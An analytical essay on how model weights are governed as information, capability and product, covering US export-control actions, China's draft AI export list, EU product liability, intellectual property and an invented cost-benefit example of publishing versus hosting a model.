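Almost every general-purpose technology is dual-use. For example, extortionists use spreadsheets and terrorists use electricity. If the possibility of harmful use were enough to justify restricting weights, it would also justify restricting the operating system of every computer.

Shevlane does identify one way in which AI models are unusual. Even a model built only for good purposes may be dual-use, because other people can retrain it for bad ones. But this applies to weak models as well as powerful ones, so a developer can't use it to decide which weights to worry about.

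To make a narrower claim, one has to specify who could do what. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they run their tests, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expertise and at least a million dollars, whereas the people in the laboratory trial were novices with eight weeks and no outside help. A reassuring result for one type of attacker is therefore weak evidence about the other.

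A claim that a model is dual-use also needs a comparison with the other tools available. Saying only that GLM-5.2 is dual-use gives no reason to do anything. If a beginner with a few hundred dollars could use the model to break into a small hospital's network, and could not do it with anything else available, that would be a serious reason to withhold the weights. Evaluators could test whether this was true.

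Comparing each new model only with the latest rival can hide a gradual increase in risk. If a developer releases any model that scores at most 4 points above the best existing open model on some dangerous task, five releases could raise the best open score by 20 points. A fixed threshold such as OpenAI's High avoids this, but its definition depends on words like "meaningful", which people can interpret differently. Export law instead uses lists of technical specifications, which are easier to apply but may not reflect how dangerous a model is.

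Even a well-defined threshold needs a test that can show which side of it a model is on. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts that model, it can tighten its controls if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer planning to publish weights has to decide before release what to do if the tests are inconclusive. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

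## How export controls classify weights and access to models

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for dual-use exports, cover commodities (physical goods), software and technology. Officials must decide which of these an item is before they can require a licence to export it. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that "technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a good, a program or another technology. A computer chip is a commodity, the program that engineers use to design it is software, and the factory's instructions for making it are technology.

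The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that a company that lets foreigners use its software online is providing a service the rules don't cover and exports nothing, provided the users do not receive the source code or the underlying technology. So if an engineer in Oslo runs a simulation program on a server in Virginia, the server's owner has not exported the program.

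Under US law, a company can also export controlled technology or source code without sending it abroad. If it reveals the material to a foreigner who is in the country, the law counts this as an export to the foreigner's own country, known as a deemed export. For example, showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in a California office counts as exporting them to India. The rule does not apply to object code, so a company could give the same engineer a working copy of a program even if it had to withhold the source code.

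The regulations do not cover published material, which is roughly anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, including material on public websites. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives two reasons for the exclusion: controls on widely available information would be futile, and they would obstruct research and public debate.

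### The January 2025 rule

BIS first put model weights on its control list in the last days of the Biden administration, in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An ECCN is a classification number on the list. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which is a separate category from software (D). Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K3 does, would reach the threshold after about 160 trillion tokens.

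BIS described an AI model as a software program but classified its weights as technology. It reasoned that the weights are the valuable part of a model because the architecture and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. The category could matter a good deal to a developer's foreign staff, because giving weights to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export if the weights counted as object code.

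The rule required a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country, with conditional exceptions for companies in 18 places that BIS considered low-risk, such as Canada and Japan. BIS worried that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so it concentrated on where the files were stored. It added no restrictions on websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use the models through what Shevlane would call structured access.

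BIS also required no licence for open weights, in line with its general practice on published material, so a developer could remove the control from a model by publishing its weights. An American developer with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence or an exception to store a copy in a Brazilian data centre. If it had posted the weights on Hugging Face instead, a Brazilian company could have downloaded them without a licence, and so could a military laboratory in a country that BIS would certainly have refused.

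On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. No company ever had to seek a licence under 4E091.

### The order to Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than the rule it had abandoned. Anthropic had announced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. On the evening of June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably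 sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

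The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, who said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the partner had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared. If Anthropic was right, leaving Fable 5 online added little risk.

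On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued to block the order. It had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud.

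Three days later Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick could still change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

Commerce withdrew the restrictions on June 30 after two and a half weeks of negotiation, an outcome S&P Global (2026) calls a partial reversal. Legion dropped its suit once international access returned, according to its law firm's notice, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order had been lawful. Commerce has not given up the theory behind the order. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that companies now knew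 the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Does a reply export anything?

The Commerce Department could have been trying to control the weights, the dangerous things the models might write, or any foreign use of the models. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best. But when Anthropic hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers, so controlling the weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights, perhaps including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

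To restrict ordinary use by foreigners in the United States, Commerce would have to show that answering their questions "releases" the model to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this interpretation strained. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that briefly seeing an item, or merely being able to access it, may not be enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract sees the summary, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

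A bill in Congress also suggests that BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought new authority was necessary. This is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about powers an agency may already have.

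The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' capabilities this way. Commerce could argue that access gives away the model little by little, and so amounts to a release.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a release of the model when the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release of its source. The user of a hosted model gets even less, since the recipient of object code at least has the program. However, this argument only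 helps people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the better answer is that Anthropic does not send the model anywhere.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights, so the government's argument makes more sense as a case for controlling capabilities. But the regulations have no category for capabilities as such. The argument is also a poor one for a total ban, because someone distilling a model sends far more questions than a lawyer summarising a contract, and Commerce could have asked Anthropic to limit the volume.

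### Replies as controlled information

A model's reply could also be controlled technology, whether or not the model itself is controlled. The regulations define technology by its content, so a detailed design for a radar component needs a licence whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. Just Security's article on outputs argues that existing law clearly covers such replies, under both Commerce's rules and the State Department's rules for military items.

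The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the military rules. The testers asked models from four American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment, without trying to trick them. Each model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show that the information would work.

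If a model's reply is an export, Just Security suggests that the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The exclusion for published material might not protect the company, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something no one has published, and a private answer to one person is not a publication.

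Companies would find such a rule very hard to follow, because a chatbot answers in seconds, generally without information about who is reading. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the answer can depend on the reader's nationality. A reply that needs no licence when sent to a Canadian in Canada might be unlawful to send to a Russian in Russia.

This theory is still more plausible than treating every chat as a release of the model. It would support a much narrower order, which might require a licence for working code to attack a power station but would not require one for a reply about French grammar. But the theory does not match Lutnick's letter, which, according to Harvard Law Review, named the two models without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. Lutnick also relied partly on a provision about military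 intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for restricting a Canadian who writes software for lawyers.

Controlling the information in a model's replies would also miss some of what worried the government. A foreign user could have a hosted model break into a company's network and get back only the customer list, which export law could treat as harmless.

### China's draft list

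On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, and asked for comments by November 15. In the meantime, companies have to register before exporting a listed technology.

The magazine analysis *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes the draft's thresholds. China would ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and restrict exports of models trained on "important data". It would also restrict exports of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The ranking test comes closest to regulating capability directly, but whether a model meets it can depend on what competitors release.

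*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, explains how the ministry would apply the list. Whether a developer needs a licence depends mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a bank in Thailand wants to use a restricted Chinese model. The developer needs a licence if the bank installs the model on its own servers, but not if the bank sends requests to the developer's programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the same distinction. A Chinese company that deploys a model on its own cloud abroad would need a licence but get it almost automatically.

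The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters, which puts them over the threshold. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so they are exempt. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so by Rong's reading it would need a licence to deploy the model on a foreign customer's servers. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time would also need a licence, but the ministry promises to require little more than a notification to grant one.

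| | US rule of January 2025 | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Licence for two named models | Licence for restricted models; ban for those trained on core data |
| Foreign use through a website, app or interface | No new restriction | Licence for two named models | No licence |
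| Weights already public | No licence | Did not arise | No licence |
| Publishing weights for the first time | No licence | Did not arise | Near-automatic licence for restricted models |
| What became of it | Rescission announced in May 2025 | Withdrawn on June 30 | Draft, with registration in the meantime |

China's draft treats access and published weights much more like the abandoned American rule than like the order to Anthropic. It seems to have made little difference to open releases so far. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the registration rule was in force.

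China has commercial as well as security reasons for its controls. In 2025 Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. 荣 thinks this case was an important influence on the new list. The interim rule requires companies to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad or come under foreign control, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

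The ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code automatically and restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI. A general-purpose model may be able to do both, and the ministry's public explanation does not make clear whether the model's weights would fall under those entries.

### Should publication remove the control?

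Once anyone can download a model, requiring a licence to export it achieves very little. A law-abiding company would need a licence to send a foreign customer a file that the customer could download directly. Exempting weights that are already public therefore makes sense even to someone who sees them purely as a capability.

The January 2025 rule also let developers publish previously unpublished weights without a licence, which is harder to justify. The weights are still private when the developer decides whether to publish them, so a control could still be effective. For a regulator worried about capability, publication is the most extensive export possible, because it reaches every recipient that a licensing officer would have turned down. BIS wanted to keep closed weights from thieves and from middlemen who might pass them to hostile states, but those states can download published weights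 directly from sites such as Hugging Face.

Under the rule as BIS explained it, open weights were exempt however capable the model was, so an American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would have been exempt. One could defend the exemption by arguing that open weights do more good than harm. BIS cited the NTIA's 2024 review of open-weight models, and the argument may have been reasonable for the models available then, but whether it holds for other models depends on what they can do.

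The exemption for published weights is easier to defend if export controls exist to protect a country's technological lead. This is a stated aim of American export law, and China's response to the Manus sale suggests a similar concern. A developer that publishes its weights has already given competitors the benefit of its training, so the state has little left to protect. Some governments may even gain from publication. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open releases have brought Chinese models into use around the world and could bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Webster infers that Beijing did not consider the risks of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 unacceptable, since it could have stopped their release.

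Where the concern is misuse, the exemption has some strange results. If a company's replies can be controlled exports, Anthropic might need a licence before Claude could give certain technical advice to a user in Shanghai. The same user could download an American open-weight model and get the same advice on their own computer. No American company would have sent that advice, so it is hard to say who would have exported it. A company with a closed model would then have more legal duties than one that had published an equally capable model, even though only the first could cut off a user who misused it.

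The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their weights. Baidu could free ERNIE 5.0 from most of the proposed licensing by doing so. Few companies would give away a model that expensive to avoid licensing, but the exemption might sway one that was undecided.

A government could instead exempt weights that are already public and review the most capable models before their first publication. China's draft would work roughly this way, because a developer would have to apply before publishing a restricted model. Near-automatic approval would give officials some notice of a release but little time to test the model. If the US government required a real review, it would probably need the safeguards that Fletcher listed in *Bernstein*, such as a short deadline for each decision.

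## Weights as a commercial product

Export controls apply before weights cross a border, while product liability determines who pays after someone has been hurt. Product liability is often strict, meaning the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

In a product liability case, a lawyer asks who supplied the product, what was wrong with it, whether a safer design existed, what warnings came with it, and whether the maker could have repaired or recalled it. These questions are harder to answer for model weights released free, with no seller, than for cars or bottles.

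### Asking the usual questions about a free file

Courts care less about the lack of a sale than about whether the supplier was acting in the course of business. A pedestrian can sue the maker of a car with faulty brakes without having bought anything from it, and free samples can count as products if a business hands them out to win customers. Moonshot is therefore in a different position from a student who uploads a model for fun.

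A defect in weights is hard to define. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. This would be rare in weights because every copy of the file is identical. A design defect affects all copies. A model that deletes a user's photographs when asked to sort them is plainly defective, but a model that writes working attack code on request has done what its user wanted, as a sharp knife does.

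In many American states, the injured person must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Research on filtering training data could help show this. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter was inexpensive and did little harm to the models' other abilities, so a court could ask why a developer had not used one. Refusal training is more like a saw guard that the user can unscrew, and American courts disagree about how far a maker is responsible when a user removes such a guard. A plaintiff might also argue that hosted access was the safer design. The developer would reply that hosted access is a different product, because a hospital that has to keep its records on its own machines could not use it.

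Warnings for open weights usually appear in the model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card and about three-quarters had some safety information, but the safety information was often a general statement that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. A specific warning, for example that fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, could help an honest user, but it would not stop a criminal, whose victims would never see it.

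The comparison with ordinary goods is weakest on recalls. A car company can write to the registered owners and offer a free repair, but a developer of open weights has no such list. Testing before release therefore has to catch many of the defects that a car company could fix later through a recall.

### Software and information in the European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) rewrote the European Union's product liability rules with software in mind. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but a correction moved the date a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Weights that a developer supplied in Europe before the new rules apply, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, seem to remain under the 1985 directive, which left open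 whether software was a product.

The new directive ends that dispute by treating software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and it names AI systems as an example. It also states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", which excludes the content of e-books and media files as well as "mere source code".

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not mention model weights. Weights differ from source code because people run them and hardly anyone reads them. inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses* treats weights inside a program as equivalent to object code, since they determine how the program behaves. The directive covers software because running it can cause damage, and the same is true of weights. The directive also counts the design file for a 3D-printed object as a product, because the file controls a machine.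 A court would therefore probably treat weights as software when they come with the code that runs them. It is less certain that a court would do so when the weights are supplied alone.

The harder question may be whether a chatbot's wrong answer is defective software or only incorrect information. The European Law Institute, a non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, has a paper on it, *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*.

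### Three mushroom models

Suppose a student in Munich fine-tunes a small model to identify mushrooms from photographs and posts the weights for free. Someone relies on the model, eats a death cap and needs a liver transplant.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. This exclusion may not cover the student, because the directive describes such software as having openly shared source code and the student may have published only weights. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the AI Act has a different test for its own open-source exemption, which expressly mentions weights. The student is also protected as a hobbyist, even if the release does not qualify as open source, because the directive covers only products supplied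 in the course of a commercial activity. The student could lose both protections by charging for the model, or by collecting users' personal data in exchange for it and using that data for something other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

Now suppose that a company publishes the mushroom model's weights for free and sells a faster hosted version. The directive can still cover the free weights, because it includes products that a business gives away, for example in a sponsoring campaign. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, the Austrian blogger and software maker Januschewsky (2026) considers a similar case, a free tool on a company's website, and thinks with some hesitation that the business connection outweighs the lack of a price. That reasoning seems right for weights too when they advertise the paid service. Moonshot would have a particularly weak claim to the exclusion for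 a future model released on Kimi K3's terms, because that licence requires large resellers to negotiate a separate agreement, so the model is not free for everyone to use.

A disclaimer would not protect the company either. Common open-source licences offer software "as is" and reject all liability, but the directive does not let a contract limit an injured person's rights. If the company is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. But if a forager downloads the file directly from a foreign company, there may be no importer or representative to sue.

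In the third case, a business builds the weights into a foraging app and charges five euros for it. The business is liable for the whole app, including the weights. It is liable alone if it used the student's model, but if it used the company's, both may be liable, and the injured person can demand the full amount from either. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a carmaker and an AI developer that could both be liable if a faulty model causes a self-driving car to hit someone.

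According to the German government's explanation of its bill, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the maker of a faulty component can be liable even if the component would not count as a product by itself. The explanation is mainly about digital services, but a component can be any intangible item. So a court might hold a commercial developer liable for weights inside an app without deciding whether weights alone are software.

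The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the app's design, for example if the model output "edible" with only 55 percent confidence and the app displayed the word in green letters.

### Who answers for a modified model?

The app business might also fine-tune the weights. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

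Under the first condition, a business that modifies open weights could argue that its change was not substantial if the original developer had foreseen it. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI studied what would happen if someone removed the model's refusals. A business that makes such a change might still count as a manufacturer for another reason, such as selling the model under its own name.

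A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is fairly easy to show if someone has replaced the seat of a bicycle and the brakes fail. It is much harder for a fine-tuned model, because the same weights contribute to answers on many subjects.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes a simpler principle. Developers should answer for training and release, product builders for what they let a model access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. The directive broadly agrees, but gives more weight to compensation. A victim does not have to work out how much of the blame belongs to each company before collecting from one of them.

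Control also affects how long a maker remains responsible. A company that hosts a model can change it at any time, so it can be liable for defects later caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The directive does not hold a maker responsible when the owner of a product fails to install an update. Publishing the weights could therefore leave a developer with less continuing liability than hosting, although a court might decide that the ability to post new versions is enough control. Claims generally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but copies of the weights may circulate for longer.

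### What the directive leaves out

If an attacker strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot claim compensation under this directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work, and purely financial losses. The hospital would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

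A patient injured because the attack delayed an operation could claim compensation, but would have to show that the model was defective. The directive takes account of foreseeable misuse, but its example is a machine operator who loses concentration, which is very different from deliberate crime. The patient might have a stronger claim against the maker of the hospital's own software, because an attacker's involvement does not reduce a maker's liability for a security flaw that made its product defective. European product law is therefore much better suited to harm from models that malfunction than to harm from criminals using models that work as designed.

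It does make the honest user's case easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect was likely. A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence could matter for AI models, whose faults often appear only in use. Finland will not allow it, according to Reed Smith.

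National governments have to put the directive into their own laws, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count in August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria had published a draft, but according to Januschewsky the government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4. An individual cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to use the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

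### American cases on mushrooms, charts and chatbots

In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, and that strict liability for them could discourage people from sharing what they think. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

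The injured readers had compared the encyclopedia to an aeronautical chart, which was a good argument because courts had repeatedly held chart makers strictly liable. One chart showed the approach to Las Vegas in two drawings that seemed to have the same scale, although one covered three miles and the other fifteen. Its maker was also held liable in another case for accurately drawing a faulty procedure that the government had issued. The *Winter* court replied that a chart is like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use one. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might, like a chart, count as a product.

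Weights are closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia, since people use them to get a result. But the model may give the forager a paragraph much like one in the encyclopedia. The chart cases help the forager if the complaint is that the app mixed up two photographs, but the publisher's defence becomes more plausible if the complaint is that the model described a species incorrectly.

A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed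 the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app.

The claim against Google matters most for weights because it suggests that a company can be liable for an app it did not sell. But the judge was only deciding whether the case could continue, and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The case then settled, so no appeal court reviewed the order. American law also generally protects the supplier of a sound component unless the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the defective product. Someone who posts weights for strangers to download usually takes no part in that integration. Developers of open weights may therefore face less risk of such liability in the United States than in Europe, unless the weights themselves are defective.

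The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### What a developer owns

Weights are an expensive asset for the company that trained them, and secrecy is the most reliable way to protect them. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can keep this protection while offering hosted access to a model, but loses it permanently by releasing the weights openly. A leak may also end the protection once enough people have the file, although the company can still sue whoever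 leaked it.

Copyright is a doubtful substitute. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect weights, at least in American law. Copyright requires a human author and does not cover purely functional things, and a training program sets the weights according to how well they work. A developer could reply that choosing the training data is creative, as Paradis argues in the free-speech debate, but no court has settled this. A developer's weights may therefore contain copies of other people's songs, as the Munich court held, without the developer having any copyright in the weights.

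This matters for safety because a licence usually gets its force from copyright. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. If one user accepts a ban on making sexual images of real people and passes the file to another, the ban may not bind the second user. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, even though people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make such images. They think legislators should decide which uses to forbid, partly because private terms can also obstruct research and competition.

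Many developers do not try to restrict use. In Chae and colleagues' sample, only 21.2 percent of models had an acceptable use policy, and 61.4 percent had permissive open-source licences, which let people use the model for almost anything. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it and the licences are mostly permissive.

### Judging arguments from interested companies

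Keeping weights secret protects a company's investment and may also protect the public, so it can be hard to tell which reason led a company to withhold them. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 the year after it withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Anthropic has warned about GLM-5.3, a free rival to the models it sells. The dri.es essay points out that rules only the largest laboratories can meet could shield them from competition without making anyone safer.

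Companies that favour open weights have commercial interests too. Moonshot's free models advertise its hosted service, and a business that cannot match the best closed models may still attract customers by giving its own away. Sellers of chips and cloud computing benefit when models are free, because customers have more to spend on running them. The founder of Drupal, whose company depends on open-source software, openly supports open weights, but his commercial interest does not make the arguments in his essay wrong.

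A motive is a reason to check someone's claims, particularly those that outsiders cannot check. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Its developer would call it dangerous 90 percent of the time if it were, but also 60 percent of the time if it were not, because the warning is good publicity and justifies withholding the weights. The warning should then raise the estimate only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. If an independent laboratory would give the same warning 80 percent of the time for a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time for a safe one, its warning alone would raise the estimate from 20 to about 67 percent.

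A company that wants to publish its weights also has a commercial reason to report tests in which the model did badly at hacking and leave out those in which it did well. It helps to ask which tests the company ran, which results it published, and whether it follows its own rule when that costs it money. Moonshot accepted a somewhat weaker model when it removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training. That is better evidence of sincerity than a statement would be, but it does not show that Moonshot removed enough.

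Readers can rely less on trust when they can check an argument's premises. Anthropic reported that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, and anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the test. Outsiders can't check a claim about a closed model in the same way unless its developer gives them access. A company that withholds weights for safety reasons therefore has a particular reason to give independent testers access, including some who want to prove it wrong.

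## How each classification changes the case for withholding

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that writes software well and can also break into small, poorly defended networks. A rival will publish the weights of an equally good model in six months. Until then, the developer can publish its own weights, keep the model secret, or host it. Whether someone thinks of the weights as information, a capability or a product will affect what they notice about this choice and which remedies they think of.

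| Property of the weights | As information | As a capability | As a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy them | One leak can reach everyone | Attackers can use them outside a host's controls | The maker does not know who has them |
| Nobody can take them back | Secrecy works only before release | Tests have to come before release | The maker cannot carry out a recall |
| A computer can run them | Matters little, since the user may learn nothing | Matters most | Makes them more like software than like a book |
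| People cannot read them | Weakens the comparison with a secret document | Evaluators have to run them to find out what they do | Customers cannot spot defects, so the maker must test and warn |
| A rival's model can replace them | Secrecy loses its value once the rival publishes | Release adds little harm if the rival's model is as able and as easy to get | Does not excuse a defect |
| Main remedies | Silence or delay | Hosted access and vetting of users | Liability, repair and warnings |

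The three classifications differ most in how much it matters that a rival has already released a similar model. If weights are information, there is little point in withholding what someone else has published. If they are a capability, one first has to check that the rival's model is as good, as cheap to run and as easy to strip of its safeguards. If they are a product, the rival's release matters much less, because a company that sells weak ladders can't usually defend itself by showing that its competitors' ladders are just as weak.

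### One decision in invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and a unit could stand for a million dollars of benefit or harm. Publishing the weights brings 6 units of benefit and 10 units of harm a month. Hosting the model brings only 4 units of benefit a month, because some people cannot use a hosted model. It brings only 2 units of harm, because the host can turn some attackers away. The count stops after six months, when the rival's model becomes available to everyone regardless of what the developer did.

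| Choice | Benefit a month | Harm a month | Total over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 6 | 10 | 36 − 60 = −24 |
| Keep the model secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host the model | 4 | 2 | 24 − 12 = +12 |

If the weights are treated as dangerous information, the obvious choice is between releasing them and keeping them secret, because it is hard to let people use a secret without revealing it. Secrecy beats release by 24 units. Anyone who thinks of the weights as a capability will also consider hosting, since people can use a tool without owning it, which is the main attraction of structured access. Hosting beats secrecy by 12 units.

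Treating the weights as a product makes the developer's finances relevant. Suppose the developer earned 2 of the 6 units of monthly benefit by selling support for the published model, and had to pay for a quarter of the harm. It would earn 12 units and pay 15, so publishing would lose it 3. If the law exempted it from liability, it would gain 12 and would probably publish, even though total harm would exceed total benefit by 24.

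An exemption that covers only published weights could also lead a developer to publish a model's weights instead of hosting it. If hosting earned the same 2 units a month and carried the same liability, the developer would make 12 − 3 = 9 units. It would host the model if it were liable either way, but publish the weights if only publishing made it exempt. The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software would probably not cover a business like this one, but the directive excludes so much of the harm caused by criminals that the effect could be similar.

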